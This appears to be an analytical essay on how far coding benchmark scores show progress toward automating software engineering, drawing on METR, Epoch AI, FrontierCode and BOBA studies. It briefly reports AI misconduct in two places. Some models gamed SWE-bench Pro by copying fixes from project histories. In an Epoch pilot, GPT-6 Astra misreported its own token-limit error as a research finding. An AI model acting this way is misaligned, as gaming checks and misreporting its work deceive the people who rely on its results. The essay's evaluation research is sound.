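Developers already partly disclose memorization in notes to their scores. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 included a note to its SWE-bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", but the note didn't include an estimate of how many points memorization may have added.

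Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it built or checked the tasks. Private tasks are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults found in Pro.

A full public audit trail would list the names that hidden tests require, giving future models the details they are missing. OpenAI has suggested password-protecting benchmark data to keep it out of training sets, and the most revealing parts of an audit could be protected the same way. The number of faulty tasks, the review method and the score on the clean subset would not help a model solve the tasks, so there is little reason to withhold them.

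### Why a new benchmark seems to restart progress

When the standard test changed from Verified to Pro, the leading scores dropped from around 80% to the fifties and then climbed quickly. The drop came from the change of test, not from worse models, and the climb does not show that progress had sped up. Several models have scores on both benchmarks, so readers can compare the same improvement on each.

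| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap in points | Passes per failure on Verified, divided by the same figure on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 41.8% | 33 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19 | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16 | 4.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15 | 5.2 |

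From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, the score rose by 15 points on Verified and 27 on Pro. But the number of passes per failure grew more on Verified, the older benchmark (5.0-fold, compared with 3.6-fold on Pro). The point gains differ mostly because Pro's scores started near the middle of the scale, where the same proportional increase in passes per failure adds the most points.

The comparison also helps interpret the flat half-year. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the ratio of passes to failures grew 1.4-fold on Verified and 1.6-fold on Pro. If the highest possible score on Pro is 76%, the ratio of the score to the points still available grew 1.9-fold. Both Pro figures are well below the 3.5-fold growth that a hard ceiling of 83.6% on Verified would imply. This is a rough check because GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 ran under different conditions on Pro, but it suggests that the plateau hid moderate progress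 rather than a great leap.

Scores keep starting low again on new tests. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 long tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. Even a new version of the same benchmark can lower scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), down from 54.6% on version 1.1.

### Scales that merge many benchmarks

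The last column of the table stays fairly steady, between 3.5 and 5.2, while the gap in points halves. Merged scales use this kind of regularity. If a model has about four times as many passes per failure on Verified as on Pro, we can estimate its score on one benchmark from its score on the other. A model that scored 60% on Pro would have 1.5 passes per failure there and about 6 on Verified, which is a score of roughly 86%.

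The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does this for many benchmarks at once. It gives each model *m* one number for ability, *a*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *d*, and a slope, *k*, for how sharply scores rise with ability. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(a_m-d_b)}}$$

Researchers can compare an old benchmark with a new one by using the scores of models tested on both, so lower scores on a harder test need not look like a fall in ability. A saturated benchmark also does little harm, because the leading models still score differently on harder ones.

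The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, though a model may be strong in mathematics and ordinary at programming. It also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every generation of models. If newer models have seen more of the answers, the method overestimates their ability. The curve in the formula rises to 100%, so if broken tasks make the highest achievable score lower than that, improvements near the maximum look smaller than they were.

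Averaging over many tests reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, possibly helped by memorisation, but only a month or two ahead on average across many good benchmarks.

The choice of tests still matters, especially when a scale combines only a few. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied fixes from project histories. The agents stayed the same, but The Decoder reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

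Scores from different merged scales are not comparable either. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on the company's broader Intelligence Index, with 65 points. The same model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a period that includes the months when scores on Verified barely changed.

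## From fixed issues to automated software engineering

A system that resolves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily do 80% of a software engineer's work. For the score to carry over to the job, the tasks must resemble that work in kind and in the time they take, and projects must be willing to accept the patches that pass the hidden tests. A system that succeeds on separate tasks must also keep succeeding when each piece of work builds on the last, and using it must leave people with less to do.

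### Tasks and hours

Verified consists mostly of short bug fixes in a few well-known Python projects. According to the Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite, the average fix changes 1.87 functions, and 78% of the changes touch only functions, not classes, the larger units of Python code. Engineers also design features and work from vague requests. Brand and Denain conclude that a score near the top would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own, which would free engineers for design and new features. The score doesn't measure how much of an engineer's week goes to such issues, which varies from job to job.

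Even within Verified, the share of tasks resolved differs from the share of work done, because the unresolved tasks tend to be the long ones. Suppose a typical task takes 8 minutes in the band under 15 minutes, 30 minutes in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, 2 hours in the band from one to four hours, and 8 hours in the band over four hours. The 500 tasks then add up to about 264 hours, and the 45 longest take 108 of them. A system that resolved every task under an hour and no others would score 91% but do 59% of the work.

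### Whether a project would accept the patch

Hidden tests check what code does when it runs. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. To measure the difference, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. The oldest model was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results exclude the 31 patches that had not passed the hidden tests.

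METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and asked the maintainers to review it as they would a real pull request. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

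METR therefore expresses each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the 68% rate for human patches, so a model whose patches are accepted on 34% of tasks gets 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, these gaps imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

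The human rate is the least certain figure in this comparison. It is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars leave out. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true human rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, so it would remain substantial in both cases. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

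Some rejections concerned style or the project's standards. The more serious ones were for patches that broke other code or didn't resolve the issue, which adds to the evidence that some wrong patches pass Verified's tests. GPT-5 did well on the tests but was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. But the review was also more lenient than usual, because the maintainers ignored missing tests.

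Acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score on the adjusted scale. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, shrinks to 4.1 points when the sample includes only models that led the field at release, and reverses in scikit-learn.

A difference of about this size would have appeared even if the quality of passing patches had not changed. The number of passing patches rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, a gain of roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same share of these patches throughout, a little over half on the adjusted scale, acceptance would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than the test score. So the study gives no reason to think models were learning to pass tests at the expense of good code.

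### FrontierCode

Human review is too slow to repeat for every new model, so Cognition tried to record maintainers' judgement once and apply it automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the criteria a patch should meet. Failing any criterion marked as a blocker would stop a merge, while the remaining criteria are signs of quality that a patch could lack and still be merged.

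Several of the checks address faults in SWE-bench's grading. A language model can adapt the tests to a patch's function names, so a correct patch doesn't fail just because its names differ from the developers'. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Other limits restrict which files a patch may touch and how much it may change.

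One task is to write a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it wherever the program prints a warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

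Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. The same model can therefore look like a very capable contributor or a nearly useless one, depending on which tasks a reader has in mind.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a capable agent should infer. For example, if a user reports a bug and closely related code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

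The 49.1% is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all earns a weighted share of the remaining marks. The average score is therefore

$$\text{score} = \text{pass rate} \times \text{average mark of the patches that pass}$$

If passing patches earned an average of 85% of the marks, a score of 49.1% would mean that 58% of patches cleared every blocker. Cognition reports pass rates separately for version 1.1, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the score, so the score and the pass rate are easy to confuse.

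The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from what the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding cases that the merged code missed. Some of the merged human patches might fail this standard. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination, so outsiders can't check how many.

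The stricter standard widens the gap between some models. Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 10 points on version 1.1 and by 28 on version 2.0. A model that does well with a complete specification may do much worse when it has to infer what the user left out.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is meant to turn a benchmark score into something closer to a statement about work. Researchers record how long each task takes a person, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve for how its success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

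$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here *T*₅₀ is the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon on METR's own tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was under three months.

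The faster growth on Verified probably comes from differences in how METR measured task length. METR paid people to do its own tasks and timed most of them. For Verified, it used the reviewers' estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code. That assumption matters most for small fixes, where an outsider may spend an hour finding a line that takes a minute to change. Most of the small fixes that METR timed took longer than estimated.

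If the estimates are too short mainly for easy tasks, they understate the horizons of early models, which solved little else. They understate the horizons of later models less, so growth seems faster than it was. In the merge study, horizons based on the hidden tests rise from 4 to 50 minutes in about 15 months, doubling every four months. If the tasks labelled 4 minutes really took 12 and the longer labels were right, the doubling time would be seven months.

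METR also calculated horizons with the maintainers' decisions in place of the tests:

| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

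When maintainers judge the work, the newest model's time horizon is about a sixth as long, and GPT-5 falls from slightly ahead of Opus 4 to behind it. METR is confident that the horizons differ in length but not that they grow at different rates, because the margin of error for the difference in growth runs to years.

Verified is poorly suited to this method because so few of its tasks are long. A long horizon has to come from extending the curve past nearly all the data, as did the 34.4 hours that a LessWrong commenter derived for Claude Mythos Preview.

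### Twenty requests in a row

Besides taking on tasks longer than a single issue, engineers build on their own earlier work, including their mistakes. Every SWE-bench task starts from code that people wrote and checked, so a bad patch affects only the result of that task.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) studies the effect of removing that protection. It takes 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and gives them to ten models in the same scaffold. Each request opens a new conversation, and the agent starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. Nobody tells the agent whether its earlier work was right, or even that there was earlier work.

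On average the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. The two figures count different things, since a chain succeeds only if the final code passes the hidden tests for all 20 requests. An agent with an independent 95% chance on each request would get all of them right

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. The agents got every request right at the first try, without ever breaking an earlier one, in 39% of chains. The 51% is higher because it also includes chains in which they repaired the damage before the end. Much of the drop from 95% is therefore just the result of having 20 chances to fail.

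But mistakes also make later requests harder. Within the chains, the ten models completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests. Opus 5.5 succeeded on the next request 96.5% of the time when no earlier requests were still failing, and 78.1% of the time when three or more were. Part of this gap exists because difficult requests tend to come together. To separate that from the effect of earlier mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests starting from the developers' own code, and failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points lower.

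When every earlier request had passed its tests, agents built on agent-written code about as well as on human-written code, with success rates within four percentage points of each other. The problem was that agents submitted incorrect work after their own tests passed, then built on it. Having another model review the work helped little, because the models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

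After each failed request, the researchers told the agent that verification had failed and allowed one repair. This raised average completion from 51% to 59%, though the repairs also broke working code more often. A developer who tries each feature before asking for the next can give the same feedback, so the 51% applies to agents working entirely alone, as full automation would require.

The chains also have weaknesses. Many of the projects are small, and language models wrote the specifications. Twenty consecutive requests don't always depend on one another, so the study may understate what happens when they do.

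### Private code

Most professional software is private, and its rules appear in no model's training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of tasks from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to work out these rules from the code and the connected services. If the tax service refuses an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still send the invoice.

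Claude Fable 5.1 did best with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. These scores are far below those on Verified, but they come from only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each model eight times on every task, so the 80 results per model make the sample look larger than it is. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, the standard error of the top score is between 5 points (if every task is equally hard for the model) and 15 points (if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others). The 5-point gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance.

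A low score also doesn't show that the tasks were hard because they were private. They involve several services at once and come with short, incomplete instructions, which could also make them hard. A fair test of unfamiliarity would need public tasks of the same size and kind for comparison, as it would for the startup code in SWE-bench Pro.

### Whether it saves time

Even an agent that often fails can be worth using if checking its work is cheap. Let *t* be the time a developer needs to do a task by hand, *c* the time needed to write the request and review the result, and *q* the chance that the result is acceptable. If a bad result is worthless, using the agent takes *c* + (1 − *q*)*t* on average, which is less than *t* only when

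$$c < q\,t$$

In METR's merge study, maintainers accepted a patch on about 23% of all tasks before any adjustment. At that rate, an agent saves time on a two-hour job only if writing the request and reviewing the patch take less than 28 minutes. The true limit is higher, because a rejected patch may still contain something useful.

METR measured AI's effect on working time directly in a randomized trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

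METR notes that the best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of Verified on their own. A score of about half was thus compatible with no time saved for these developers. AI was less likely to help them because they already knew the code well and worked to high standards. Someone new to a project might have saved time instead of losing it. The trial also tested people working with a model, while Verified tests a model working alone, so the two results don't contradict each other.

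METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably now speeding developers up rather than slowing them down. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. These estimates probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others kept the tasks on which they most wanted AI out of the trial.

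The developers in the first trial misjudged how fast they worked, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Their refusal to work without AI a year later is better evidence that they valued the tools, though people may also prefer work that feels easier.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI has tested current models on its own staff's work, which includes some coding but also research planning and graphic design. The first round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee.

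A result that meets 65% of the requirements still needs someone to find and fix the other 35%. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who read only the write-up could have missed the error.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that calls for judgement. Since Verified consists of clearly defined coding, its scores probably overstate how well models can do the whole job. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes a test understate how much of the work they have taken over.

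In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that by then led the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### The change that the scores did foretell

If Verified had measured only skill at Verified, its rise would have left other tests unchanged. Instead, newer models also do better on tests with different tasks and different ways of marking:

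| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon by maintainers' decisions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2 minutes | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 8 minutes |
| FrontierCode | Claude Opus 4.8: 34.3% (hardest 100 tasks, first version) | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.6% (version 1.1) |
| BOBA, chains completed | Claude Opus 4.8: 39.2% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.7% |
| Real-SWE | GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 33.8% |

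The BOBA result is the most informative because it measures sustained work, which Verified leaves out. The share of completed chains rose by 27 points from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to Opus 5.5, released four months later in September. Memory of public code doesn't seem to explain the gain. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce some of the projects' code nearly word for word, but did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they remembered.

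By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. People who took the 2024 rise in SWE-bench scores as a sign that models would soon write much of the world's new software were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it as an artefact of an easy test.

The share of code that AI writes also provides evidence hidden tests can't, because these companies run the code in their own products and deal with the consequences when it fails. Their engineers can also send a patch back several times before accepting it, which METR's maintainers could not do. AI could therefore write a high share of the code in the finished product even if few of its first attempts were accepted.

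The share of code written by AI can rise without AI replacing any human work. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a week starts using agents that add another 900, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer still writes as much as before. The extra 900 lines may be valuable features, or tests, experiments and temporary tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. Agents also raise the share when they write longer code than necessary.

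Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes 30% of an engineer's time and agents take over all of it, the same work needs 70% of the hours, so output per engineer can rise by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-0.3} \approx 1.43 \text{ times}$$

Reviewing the agents' work reduces the gain. To go further, agents would have to take over the rest of the job, including deciding what to build and checking whether it works. The BOBA results suggest that they are still weak at checking.

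The leading AI companies are also an unusual sample. Their engineers know the models better than anyone, can use unreleased versions, and can arrange their code and tests to suit the models. A bank with 30-year-old software and strict rules about who may change it could get much less from the same model. Cognition has a commercial interest in automation and believes AI has made engineers dramatically more productive, but it still calls the problem of automating their work "far from solved", because models misread what users want and people have to step in.
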